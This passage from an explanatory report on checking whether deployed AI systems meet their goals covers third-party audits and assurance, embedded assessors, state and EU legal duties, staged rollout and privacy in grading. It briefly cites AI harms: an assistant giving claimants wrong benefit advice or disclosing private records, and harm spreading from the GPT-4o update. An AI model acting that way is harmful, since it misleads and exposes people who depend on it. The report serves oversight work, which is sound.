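None of the judges in the table has both full access and no stake. They can partly make up for one another's limits if the developer releases enough data. For example, the American insurers' institute used Waymo's published mileage to check the company's results. Customers are easy to overlook, but they can check a system too. The University of Michigan's hospital, a customer of Epic, compared the predictions of Epic's sepsis model with what happened to its own patients.

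Any judge also needs a criterion. Vadlamani and colleagues point to the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. Two auditors who apply this rule to the same hiring records will reach the same answer. Safety has few rules like this, and many researchers assume they will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it. If the agency hires an auditor for G1, how the agency defines "materially wrong" will affect the result more than which firm it chooses.

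Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, think that auditing results is not enough. They borrow a distinction from accounting. An audit checks whether a company's records are accurate, usually after the event, while assurance also examines how the company produces them and aims to improve the process. Their assessor works from four documents:

- a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
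- interview questions for each group, from leaders to the people the system affects
- a rubric that compares the work and its results with good practice
- a template for the report, including recommendations

For the benefits assistant, the interviews might reveal that everyone thinks someone else updates the rulebook. An auditor who only graded the assistant's answers would find the resulting errors months later.

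Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that tags business documents for a large company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system. But they ran both pilots themselves, so it isn't clear that an ordinary assessor would do as well. They also don't try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, so an orderly process is weak evidence that the assistant meets G1. They define a third party as someone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which leaves open who pays that person.

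Assessors may get better access if they work inside the company. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, that embedded assessors can look more deeply and flexibly at risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. But assessors who spend months at a company also come to see its staff as colleagues and need its cooperation to stay, which may make them less independent.

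The profession has few rules of its own so far. By September 2026 California's legislature had passed two bills to create some. One would set up a process for designating qualified independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for both in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), and conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and advises on good practice, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it is not trying to impose requirements.

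### What the law requires

Most legal duties in this area concern incidents and severe risks. Few oblige anyone to show that a system achieved what its makers intended.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk because they know most about their own models. The law also makes them disclose the evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking their claims. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists the main duties. In California, developers must publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report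 critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of the three would show the agency whether its assistant gives accurate advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers "catastrophic" risks under the California law and "systemic" risks under the European Union's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. A developer could follow such a framework perfectly and still have a chatbot that gave thousands of people wrong advice about housing benefit.

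The EU's AI Act comes closer for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. One of these is accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, so the customer has a figure to hold the provider to. A separate article covers the reporting of serious incidents. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems like these, so a buyer should check the current date. A tool like Amsterdam's Smart Check is more likely to count as high-risk than an assistant that only explains benefit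 rules, which may fall outside the class.

In the United States, makers of medical devices must provide most of their evidence before sale. For many devices, the maker must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of an AI device can also submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future updates, their risks and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. After sale, makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA can order further studies of particular devices, but it has not generally required makers to keep proving that an AI device works as well in clinics as it did in the application. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices'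 performance in clinical use.

Duties to report incidents and duties to show results can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. If the assistant discloses one record in 500,000 conversations, the agency may well have to report an incident even though the assistant has met G3. If the assistant's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% for a year, it has missed G1, but there may be no single event that anyone has to report. A regulator also can't work out how often failures occur from incident reports alone.

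### Learning from people who are already exposed

Evidence from real use comes after people have relied on the system, and some will object that this makes them test subjects. The objection is strongest when people have no alternative. A claimant who needs money for rent can't go to another benefits agency. If the assistant gives her bad advice, the agency and its supplier can learn from the mistake, but she bears the loss. Harm can also spread faster than evidence, as it did with the GPT-4o update. Westover compares waiting for clear signs of danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

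Some facts, such as whether claimants read past the first line of an answer, can only be learned once the system is in use. Delaying release also harms people. If the assistant speeds up claims by five days, every month of extra testing makes thousands of people wait five days longer for money they are owed, and that harm doesn't appear in incident reports.

How far the agency should rely on later evidence depends mostly on whether it can detect the harm quickly and undo it. With wrong answers, it usually can. Suppose a new version has an error rate of 6%. If the agency gives it to everyone, claimants will receive 18,000 wrong answers in three months. If it starts with 1,000 answers and has caseworkers check each one within a day, they will find about 60 errors, three times the limit, and can phone those claimants before they act on the answers.

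Starting small doesn't help with disclosures, because a thousand conversations are far too few to check G3 and the agency can't undo the harm once a stranger has learned someone's address. The agency should therefore get most of its evidence for G3 from made-up records before it connects any real ones, and use live monitoring to catch what those tests missed. The first claimants will still face some risk, but the agency will have a reason to think it is small.

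### Privacy and consent

To check whether the assistant keeps claimants' secrets (G1), somebody has to read conversations about illness, debt and broken relationships. An AI grader reduces the number of staff who see them, but if another company runs the grader, the agency may be sending those secrets to an outsider. The agency can reduce this risk to privacy by removing names and case numbers first, sampling no more conversations than are needed for the estimate, and deleting the copies once caseworkers have settled the grades.

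Privacy advocates would go further and let evaluators read only the conversations of people who agree. Evaluators reply that people who agree may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of claimants refuse, perhaps because their circumstances are complicated or they fear an investigation. If the error rate is 5% among them and 1.8% among everyone else, the overall rate is 2.1% and the assistant has missed G1, but the agency will measure 1.8% and conclude that it passed. The people left out could also be those whom bad advice harms most. OpenAI accepted a gap of this kind when it based its forecasts only on users who let the company use their conversations.

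The advocates reply, with good reason, that consent from someone who depends on the agency may not be free. A person applying for emergency support will tick almost any box. That is a reason to ask less of claimants, and not to treat a ticked box as permission to do anything with what they typed.

For routine grading, a clear notice and an easy way to opt out seem fair, as long as opting out doesn't affect the claim and the agency publishes how many people do so. The agency can then work out how high the error rate among those people would have to be to change the verdict. In the example above, the assistant fails if that rate is more than 3.8%, which is plausible. Publishing conversations, or giving them to outside researchers, exposes claimants much more and should require their explicit agreement.
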